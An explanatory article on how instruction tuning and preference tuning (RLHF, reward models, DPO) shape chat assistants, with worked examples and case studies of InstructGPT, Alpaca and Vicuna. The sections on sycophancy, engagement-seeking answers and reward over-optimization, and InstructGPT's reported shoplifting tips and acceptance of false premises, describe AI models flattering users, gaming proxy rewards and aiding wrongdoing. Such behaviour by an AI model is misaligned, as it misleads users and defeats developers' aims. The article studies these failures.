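# Instruction tuning and arena-style preference tuning of language models: how training data and feedback signals shape behaviour

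## How a text predictor becomes a chat assistant

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT is built on a language model, a program that computes the probability of each possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train the model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. This produces a *base model*, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained to answer people. Two more rounds of training turn it into an assistant. In *instruction tuning* (called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, in many papers), the model trains on instructions paired with good answers and learns to imitate the answers. In *preference tuning*, a judge compares two answers to the same prompt, and training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely. The best-known method of preference tuning is reinforcement learning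 from human feedback (RLHF).

The judge may be a paid worker, a user of the product, another language model, or a visitor to Arena. Arena is a public website, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. Such comparisons are cheap to collect and capture qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, such as tact or clarity. They also capture anything else that swayed the judge, so if judges favour longer answers or answers that agree with them, the model can learn to give such answers.

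Suppose a user types, "Is the Great Wall of China visible from the Moon? I've always thought so." Answer A, which is correct, is "No, far too narrow." Answer B is "Yes, and what a great memory for facts you have!" The probabilities, votes and scores given below for these answers are invented for illustration, but the formulas are the ones developers use.

### What a base model does with a question

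A base model treats a question as text to continue. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. He also shows a real output from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar of 2009. The model could produce the right answer, but its training had never taught it to stop there.

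Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found the same with GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of the time. When they asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced more writing assignments. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. But they chose these prompts to show the contrast, and they report that GPT-3 did answer the question about the code roughly half the time. A base model can therefore answer questions, and a carefully worded prompt makes it more likely to do so.

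The Great Wall question adds a difficulty because the web contains both the myth and its correction, and prediction alone gives no reason to choose between them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that developers want a model to know about a misconception that half of people hold, but not to assert it in half of its answers.

### Instruction tuning: imitating good answers

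Instruction tuning begins with a format called a *chat template*, which wraps every message in markers that show whether it comes from the user, the assistant, or the system (standing instructions from the developer). The Great Wall example becomes one string containing, in order, a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a closing marker, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the approved answer, and an end marker. When someone later uses the model, the software supplies the string up to and including the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. After training on thousands of strings in which an answer follows that marker, the likely continuation is an answer followed by an end marker.

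The training rule is the old one: raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. As Lambert explains, developers change one thing. They leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model trains on producing answers and not on producing users' questions. Write x for the prompt, y for the answer, y_t for its t-th token, and π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is

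L_SFT = −Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) = −log π(y|x)

If answer A is four tokens, "No", "far", "too" and "narrow", and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, then the whole answer has a probability of 0.005, the product of the four, and a loss of 5.3. More than half of that loss comes from the first token, because the base model is much more likely to follow such a question with something other than "No". If tuning raises the four probabilities to 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the answer's probability rises to about 0.30 and the loss falls to 1.2.

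Instruction tuning changes a base model's behaviour quickly. In an exercise by Lambert, readers train a one-billion-parameter base model on a small set of human-written examples. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred updates it answers the same prompts concisely and stops where it should. Much of the ability seems to be present before tuning. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* reports that models trained only on answers, without the instructions, followed instructions afterwards, and so did models trained only on poetry. This suggests that tuning makes answering the default more than it teaches the model how answers relate to questions.

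Imitation cannot teach a model that some answers are better than others. The loss compares the model's output with one approved text, token by token, so "You can't, it's too thin" gets no credit even though it would serve the user equally well. The data also contains no bad answers, so answer B becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all answers must add up to one. If the person writing the example had believed the myth, the same procedure would have taught the model answer B. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, warns that an instruction-tuned model can still miss a constraint or produce a well-formatted wrong answer. He advises developers to test factual accuracy separately from how well the model follows instructions.

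Demonstrations are also limited in practice because good ones need someone able to write them. Rafailov and colleagues note that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert one.

### Preference tuning: from votes to a score

Suppose the instruction-tuned model gives answer A a probability of 0.30 and answer B 0.20, with the rest spread over other wordings. Between the two, A has 60 per cent of the probability and B has 40 per cent. 100 judges then compare the two answers, and 73 choose A.

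The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such a split into scores. Each answer has a score r, and

P(A beats B) = 1/(1+exp(−(r_A−r_B)))

Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73, and a lead of two gives 88. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. The votes on the Great Wall pair therefore correspond to a lead of about one point for A. The formula simplifies by placing all answers to a prompt on a single scale. If the 73 voters who chose A wanted a correction and the other 27 wanted reassurance, the scores record A's lead but not that the two groups wanted different things.

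Nobody can collect votes on every answer that a model might write, so developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict them. They usually take a copy of the instruction-tuned model and replace its last layer, the one that produces token probabilities, with a layer that produces a single number. For each judgement the loss is

L_RM = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1+exp(−z))

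If the untrained reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.5, it predicts a 43 per cent chance that A wins, and a judgement for A produces a loss of 0.85. Training raises A's score relative to B's. Once A leads by one point, each of the 73 judgements for A produces a loss of only 0.31, while each of the 27 for B produces a loss of 1.31 and pulls the scores the other way. The two pulls balance when A leads by log(73/27), or almost exactly one point. From here on, A scores 1 and B scores 0.

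### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

The reward model now stands in for the judges. The language model writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this process would drag the model wherever the scores are highest, including towards strange text that no judge ever rated. Developers therefore charge a price for moving away from the starting point. They keep a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model, π_ref, and maximize

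E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

The KL divergence is zero when each answer has the same probability under both models, and it grows as the differences increase. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

With β = 0.5, the Great Wall pair shows the trade-off between reward and penalty. If the model stays at 60 to 40, the expected reward is 0.60 and there is no penalty. If it always gives answer A, the reward is 1 and the penalty is 0.26, for a total of 0.74. The highest total, 0.79, comes from giving A 92 per cent of the time, with an expected reward of 0.92 and a penalty of 0.13.

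A short rearrangement, which both Lambert and Rafailov and colleagues set out, yields that best choice in general. Define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into −β·KL(π ‖ π*) + β·log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the model under training. The first is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*. So the optimum multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales:

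π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

For the pair, the odds on A go from 1.5 to 1.5 · exp(1/β). The table shows the resulting share of answer A, starting from 60 per cent, for three values of β. It also includes the case where the judges instead favoured the flattering answer 73 to 27.

| β | Share of A if 73 of 100 judges prefer A | Share of A if 73 of 100 judges prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 48% |
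| 0.5 | 92% | 17% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

With a weak penalty, the model almost always does what about three in four judges prefer. In the right-hand column, the votes are reversed, and the same arithmetic makes the model almost never give the correct answer. None of these formulas contains a term for truth, so whether the model's answers are true depends only on the judges and the starting model.

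### DPO: the same aim without a reward model

Reinforcement learning is awkward to run, since it keeps several models at work and needs fresh answers throughout. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), by reading the optimum backwards. Take the logarithm of π* and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The troublesome quantity here is Z(x), a sum over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for A and B, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their scores. It cancels. Put the model under training, π, in the place of π*, take the negative logarithm of the probability of the judge's choice, and the result is a loss that needs only the preference pairs and the frozen copy:

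L_DPO = −log σ( β log(π(y_chosen|x)/π_ref(y_chosen|x)) − β log(π(y_rejected|x)/π_ref(y_rejected|x)) )

At the start of training, π and π_ref are identical, so the bracket is zero, the predicted chance that A wins is 50 per cent and the loss for a vote for A is 0.69. If an update moves the model from 60–40 to 75–25 in favour of A, the odds on A double. With β = 0.5, the predicted chance then rises to 59 per cent and the loss falls to 0.53. Over all 100 votes, the loss is lowest when the split is 92 to 8, which is also the optimum for reinforcement learning.

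The two methods differ in practice. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answers, often written by other models, whereas reinforcement learning scores answers the model is currently producing. DPO also rewards only the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. Lambert describes how both probabilities can fall, with the rejected answer's falling further, while text that nobody compared becomes more likely. He reads the published comparisons as showing that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning and that the choice of data matters more than the choice of method.

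### Who does the judging

Everything above works identically whoever casts the vote, which is why the source of the votes deserves so much attention.

*Hired labellers* follow written instructions, so their judgements partly reflect what the company told them to value. Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40, and those who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. *Visitors to sites such as Arena* ask their own questions and vote without such instructions, and the site uses their votes to rank models. Neither group has to check an answer before choosing it.

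*Product users* give feedback while using the product for their own purposes. They may click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a company can also record what they do next, such as whether they carry on talking or return the following day. This later behaviour measures use rather than a considered judgement of an answer. *LLM judges* are language models that compare answers in place of people. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO-style training now get their labels this way. He also notes that GPT-4, which is often used as a judge, favoured longer answers and answers that resembled its own.

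### Sycophantic, engaging and self-promoting answers

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with, validating or flattering the user when the situation calls for correction or neutrality. Answer B is sycophantic both in confirming the false belief and in praising the user's memory. An answer can be polite without being sycophantic, as in "No, though a lot of people think so", which corrects the mistake kindly.

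An *engaging answer* leads people to use the assistant more, through longer conversations or more return visits, whether or not it helps them. Answer A would become more engaging if it ended with a line such as "Want to hear the strangest thing astronauts really can see?" It could also become more engaging by being more useful, and it is impossible to tell which happened from the number of messages. Ouyang and colleagues described this conflict in 2022, noting that a business that builds on a model may want people to spend as much time as possible on its platform, which those people may not want.

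A *self-promoting answer* contains praise for its own quality, its model or its maker in place of substance. For example, "As one of the most accurate assistants available, I can settle this for you: no" gives the user no more information than a plain "no". A judge who mistakes confidence for competence might still vote for it.

An answer can have all of these traits at once, or only some of them. For example, a flattering answer may end a conversation early, and a blunt answer can still be boastful.

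### Why a proxy comes apart from quality

A reward model's score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what developers want. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) begins with the mildest version, in which the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise. In the Great Wall pair, the noise would be the amount that the compliment raises B's score. Picking the highest-scoring answers then selects for both quality and noise, in proportion to how much each varies. If they vary equally and both follow a normal distribution, an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better in quality.

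Noise of this sort makes optimization disappointing, but quality should still keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues observed something worse. Because human votes are expensive, they let a large reward model play the part of the judges and called its verdicts the "gold" score. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and then optimized language models against the proxies. The gold score went up at first and later came down, while the proxy score kept improving. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b for fitted constants, the gold score followed

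d · (a − b·d) when they drew many answers and kept the best-scoring one

d · (a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning

In the first case, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and everything after it is *over-optimization*. A likely reason for the fall is that training moves the language model away from the kind of answers the judges compared, which is the kind the reward model scores accurately.

Training the proxy on more comparisons delayed the decline in gold score, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did hardly better than chance. In these runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the model moved from its starting point but did not raise the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. Quality can also decline under DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for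 Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO-type methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and adding a length correction to the objective did not stop the decline.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, argue that the achievable gain from preference tuning grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the permitted KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They derive this relationship from a simplified model and test it with prompts from Arena and up to 300,000 comparisons. In these tests, it explains 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles the logarithm, which raises the ceiling on the gain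 by about 41 per cent. A developer who lets the model move further than the data supports risks over-optimizing.

In all of these experiments, a model acted as the judge, and the experiments treated its score as true quality. They therefore measure how far a proxy diverges from its judge, but they cannot detect cases where the judge itself prefers the worse answer, because the gold score would rise along with the proxy. Ouyang and colleagues describe a harmless example. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, their tuned model replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved. They suspect, but did not test, that their own instructions caused this by telling labellers to reward humility about what one knows. If so, the labellers followed the instructions, the reward model learned their preference for hedging, and the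 tuned model was trained to hedge.

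## InstructGPT: example answers and rankings from hired labellers

The tuned model that hedged about the cannonball was InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues trained it in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used written demonstrations first, then ranked answers, then reinforcement learning, and this sequence became the template for later chat assistants. They also published who their labellers were and much of what they told them to value. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), InstructGPT became the default on its API, a paid service for developers, in January 2022. The deployed versions were trained on the same human feedback with a slightly different method.

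### Existing datasets rewritten as instructions

Two groups had already shown in 2021 that a model can learn to follow instructions without anyone writing new answers for it. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 existing language datasets with known answers, such as film reviews marked positive or negative and sentences paired with their translations. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that turned its records into requests such as "Please translate this sentence to French". They tuned a Google model with 137 billion parameters on the results, called it FLAN, and tested it on kinds of task that they had kept out of its training. Using the best template for each dataset, and with no worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. A model trained on the same inputs and outputs without instructions did substantially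 worse. In models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, the tuning hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues did much the same in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), with an 11-billion-parameter model called T0. Their templates came from 36 contributors at 24 institutions. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, which was about 16 times larger, on 9 of 11 datasets from tasks T0 had not been trained on.

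The FLAN and T0 collections cover tasks that a program can easily mark, but most of OpenAI's customers wanted other kinds of help. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering made up about 18 per cent of requests to OpenAI's service, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. When they tuned GPT-3 on each collection and had labellers compare the results with InstructGPT, the labellers preferred InstructGPT 78 per cent of the time against the FLAN version and 79 per cent against the T0 version. InstructGPT had an advantage because the test prompts came from the same service as its training prompts, though from different customers. The comparison is good evidence that training prompts should resemble the intended use, but only weak evidence of which data is better for translation or classification.

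### Where the prompts came from

OpenAI needed instructions to train on, but customers seldom sent them to GPT-3, which did not reliably follow them, so labellers wrote the first prompts. They invented some freely, wrote others as an instruction with several worked examples, and based the rest on uses customers had named when applying for access.

Early in 2021, OpenAI released a model tuned on this material. It could then collect the prompts that people typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out its models, where it notified users that it might train on their text. The team removed personal information and near-duplicates, kept at most about 200 prompts per user, and tested only on prompts from customers whose data was not in the training set. Over 96 per cent of the data was in English. Labellers classed 46 per cent of the customers' prompts as requests to generate text, such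 as a story or an advertisement, 12 per cent as open questions, and 11 per cent as requests for ideas.

### Who wrote and ranked the answers

The team hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers checked how often these judgements matched their own, with a soft cut-off of 75 per cent. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts and said for which topics or cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech. The screening was meant to find people alert to harmful text, but it also favoured people who already judged answers as the researchers did.

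The labellers' first job was to write demonstrations, which were example answers to prompts. The training set had 12,725 of them, 11,295 for prompts that labellers had written and 1,430 for customers' prompts. The number of separate tasks was smaller, because the team made several training items from one instruction by attaching different worked examples to it. The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for the labellers' prompts and 88 for the customers'. Later developers often had another language model write such answers instead.

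The comparison dataset was larger, with 33,207 prompts, four-fifths of them from customers. For each prompt, a labeller saw four to nine answers, scored each from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The labeller then ranked all the answers from best to worst, with ties allowed.

A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 preference pairs. If a labeller ranks four answers to the Great Wall question in the order A, C, D, B, the ranking yields six pairs: A over C, A over D, A over B, C over D, C over B and D over B. Nine answers yield 36. The training set therefore held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the team discarded ties. Each entry in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, from the same year, instead records a single choice between two answers.

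The extra pairs are cheap, but 36 pairs from one ranking carry much less information than 36 separate judgements. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass: it fitted its training examples too closely and predicted new judgements less well. Each answer appears in K−1 pairs, so the model was meeting the same text again and again. The solution was to process all the pairs from one prompt together and average their losses:

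L_RM = −(1/(K(K−1)/2)) · Σ log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

where the sum runs over every pair in the ranking. The division gives a prompt with nine answers the same weight as a prompt with four. It also saves computation, since the reward model scores each answer once and uses the nine scores for all 36 pairs.

To save money, the team had only one labeller judge the answers to most prompts. The reward model therefore rarely had direct evidence of a split like the 73 to 27 in the Great Wall example. It had to learn how opinion divides from different people's judgements of similar answers.

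### Training in three stages

Instruction tuning came first, with 16 passes over the demonstrations. The model was overfitting after one pass by the usual measure, its loss on demonstrations held back from training, but labellers preferred the answers of models trained for longer. The team therefore chose its final version by reward-model score, which predicted people's preferences better than this loss did.

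The second stage trained the reward model on the rankings. All three sizes of InstructGPT used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, because training one with 175 billion was sometimes unstable.

The third stage was reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much any one batch of answers can change the model. This stage used 31,144 prompts from customers and about 256,000 answers, and needed no new human labels. The penalty's strength, β, was set to 0.02. Labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty or with β at 2, and values between 0.01 and 0.02 worked best. In principle, developers can repeat the second and third stages by collecting rankings of the newest model's answers, but most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT were between answers from models that had only had instruction tuning.

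Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest model together took less than 2 per cent of the computation used in GPT-3's original training. OpenAI therefore described the process as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone.

### The small model that labellers preferred

Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions and good answers. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning both contributed, since labellers preferred the instruction-tuned model to GPT-3 with examples, and preferred the models with reinforcement learning to either.

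The small model was still less capable than the large GPT-3. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, it scored 55 per cent and the large GPT-3 scored 78. Labellers probably favoured the small model because it at least attempted the task, which GPT-3 often failed to do. The preference figures therefore measure how useful the answers seemed on customers' requests, and a much less capable model can still do well on them.

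### Truthfulness and toxicity

Some of the customers' tasks, such as summarising an article, require an answer that uses only the text supplied. Labellers found invented information in 41 per cent of GPT-3's answers to these tasks and 21 per cent of InstructGPT's.

The evidence from general questions is weaker. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception, like the question about the Great Wall. In the summary of their first version, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In the results section, however, they called the gains small but significant when people rated the answers, and found no gain in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Two of the test's creators had pointed out to them that its automatic ratings overstated the improvement. For the conference version, Ouyang and colleagues changed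 "about twice as often" to "more often".

Training made InstructGPT better than GPT-3 at following instructions, whether the prompt asked for polite or offensive text. When a prompt asked for polite and respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the largest InstructGPT and GPT-3 models had almost the same average score on an automatic toxicity scale, 0.234 and 0.231 respectively. When the prompt asked for "maximally biased and offensive language", InstructGPT scored 0.400 and GPT-3 only 0.285. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

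### The loss on standard tasks

Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts made the model worse at some things that nobody had asked the labellers to judge. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an *alignment tax*. To reduce it, they mixed ordinary training text back in. At each step of reinforcement learning, the model also trained to predict text from GPT-3's original training data, which adds a term to the objective:

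E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · E[log π(text)]

γ sets the weight of the added term. The table gives scores out of 100 for the largest models, tested with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Task | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | With reinforcement learning | With original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (questions that need reasoning over a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
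| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The mixture recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation and raised the HellaSwag score above its level before the loss, with little effect on labellers' preferences. It barely helped on DROP, where most of the loss had already appeared in the model trained only on demonstrations. In tests on the smallest model, strengthening the KL penalty instead failed to restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, even with β at 100 times its usual value, which sharply reduced the reward.

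### Helpfulness first in training, truth first in testing

Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Because these aims can conflict, labellers were to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to treat truthfulness and harmlessness as usually more important in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the second order reflected what they really cared about. Training on it would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, which they left to later work.

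In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 and InstructGPT were asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 replied with a list of other questions, including how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT gave practical tips, such as switching bar codes and bribing an employee. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to prioritizing helpfulness in the training data. That is plausible, but they report no comparison model trained with helpfulness ranked lower, and they call for more study of how different instructions change behaviour.

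The evaluation instructions allowed labellers to prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. For borderline cases, labellers were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good answer had to reject the premise, and "It's not totally clear" did not do so.

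InstructGPT sometimes failed that last standard. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that "some experts believe" the habit helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that few training prompts contained false premises, so the model had little chance to learn to challenge them. The result resembles sycophancy, since the model went along with a false belief, but on this explanation it could occur even if no labeller liked being agreed with.

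During the project, the researchers also rewrote confusing passages in the instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. According to *Writing great instructions*, an undated guide from Mercor, a company that supplies labellers, such revision is normal, especially early on, when unforeseen cases are common. Mercor recommends recording each clarification in a spreadsheet and numbering versions of the instructions, because newcomers struggle to catch up when changes exist only in a chat channel. This advice does not establish what any particular developer does.

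### Whose preferences the model learned

Even with the same instructions, the labellers who produced the training data disagreed in more than a quarter of cases. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, since researchers on an earlier OpenAI project disagreed about as often when they compared summaries. A second group of labellers, who had not taken the screening test, agreed more often, in 77.3 per cent of cases.

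The second group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. In a related test, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6 per cent of the choices made by labellers outside their training data, and 72.4 per cent of those made by labellers in it. InstructGPT had therefore learned more than the quirks of particular labellers. But all of these labellers were hired through the same two companies, so the tests cannot show whether other kinds of user would agree.

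Ouyang and colleagues raise this question and decline to describe their result as alignment with "human values". Their labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American, and about three-quarters were under 35. The labellers also had to guess from the prompt alone what each customer wanted.

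The researchers' preferences influenced the training data through the instructions and the chat room, and the customers' preferences influenced it through the prompts they sent. The customers were also an unusual group because, for most of the project, OpenAI admitted users from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which skewed the group towards people in the company's networks.

Collecting more votes of the same kind would not settle whose preferences should count. Ouyang and colleagues think that when a text mainly affects a minority group, for example, that group's judgement might deserve more weight than the average labeller's. They also suggest training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups, though someone would still have to choose the groups, and the resulting models could affect people outside them.

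## Alpaca, LIMA and Tülu 3: instruction data copied, selected and mixed

University groups lacked OpenAI's paid labellers and customer prompts, so from late 2022 they looked for cheaper instruction data. Some had a language model write it, others picked a small number of good answers from the web, and later projects combined many existing datasets. Their results help show what instruction tuning can change and what depends on the base model.

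### Self-Instruct: training data from the model itself

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 generate most of its own instruction data. They began with a pool of 175 tasks written by hand, each an instruction with one worked example. Their program then repeated a loop:

1. It drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and up to two generated earlier, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones.
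2. GPT-3 decided whether each new instruction was a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
3. GPT-3 wrote examples for the instruction. It normally wrote the input first and then the output. For classification tasks it wrote the output first, because the inputs otherwise leaned towards one answer. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, GPT-3 usually wrote sentences without any.
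4. The program discarded instructions that shared too much wording with one already in the pool, or that mentioned things a language model could not process, such as images. It also removed examples with obvious faults. The surviving instructions joined the pool.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and judged that 92 per cent of the instructions described a valid task, but that only 58 per cent of the outputs were correct and only 54 per cent of the examples were sound in every part.

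Tuning GPT-3 on this material still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model that OpenAI had tuned on human demonstrations. The score measures how much an answer's words overlap, in order, with those of a reference answer. Untuned GPT-3 had the usual faults of a base model, so much of the gain probably came from learning to attempt the task and finish. Wrong outputs could teach that too, since most of the flawed examples, as Wang and colleagues point out, were partly correct or had the right format.

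### Alpaca and Vicuna: copying a stronger model

In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford used the same 175 tasks for *Alpaca* but took the new examples from a stronger model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had already been through preference tuning. They trained LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on the resulting 52,000 examples. According to their notes on the code, they simplified the original loop by requesting 20 instructions at a time, treating classification like any other task, and keeping one example per instruction. The data cost less than $500. Training took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

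Five of the researchers then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model wrote each. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The result surprised them, but the test was small and the judges had helped make Alpaca. The researchers also found that Alpaca often invented facts, even compared with text-davinci-003. In one example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania instead of Dodoma. Its answers tended to be shorter than ChatGPT's, which the team attributed to text-davinci-003. The team restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to develop competing models.

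LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) followed within weeks and also used copied data. LMSYS, a group of university researchers who soon afterwards opened Chatbot Arena, collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. The prompts therefore came from actual users, though only from those who had chosen to share. Training a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the conversations cost about $300.

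GPT-4 then scored the answers of several chatbots to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total score was 92 per cent of ChatGPT's. LMSYS claimed 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality in its headline, but described the evaluation in a footnote as "fun and non-scientific". It also noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and code.

Copying another model's answers is cheap partly because its developer has already paid people to judge them. Preference tuning helped shape ChatGPT's tone, layout and refusals, and a model trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers can acquire all three without its developers training a reward model or collecting votes.

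### What raters missed in the copies

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested how much such copies acquire beyond style. They tuned models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. The main dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 answers from a collection that compares ChatGPT with human experts, and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70 per cent of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

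On standard tests, however, training on the broad dataset did not improve the models at general knowledge, programming or factual questions, and sometimes made them worse. The researchers also built a narrower dataset by having ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

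| Model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After imitation on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that it is feasible to copy one skill but not a whole assistant, at least with this amount of data. However, the test counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. Conversational training may therefore have lowered scores by making answers wordier, and the narrow dataset, whose answers were a few words long, may have raised them partly by teaching brevity. The researchers also suspect that the conversational style conflicts with what the tests require. The scores are good evidence that broad imitation added little knowledge, but weaker evidence that it removed any.

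The raters' enthusiasm is easier to explain, because the tuned models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA model also did so 13 per cent of the time, and the copy trained on the most imitation data did so 81 per cent of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83 per cent of the time. GPT-4 classed 57 per cent of LLaMA's answers as authoritative in tone before tuning, and 99 per cent after tuning on only 20 million tokens of imitation data.

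One published example is a technical question about two learning algorithms. Both ChatGPT and the copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the researchers marked the copy's as entirely wrong. A crowd worker who did not know the subject would have had to look it up to notice the errors. The researchers had also removed programming questions from the human test because crowd workers could not review them reliably, so the ratings did not cover programming, one of the skills in which the copies fell short.

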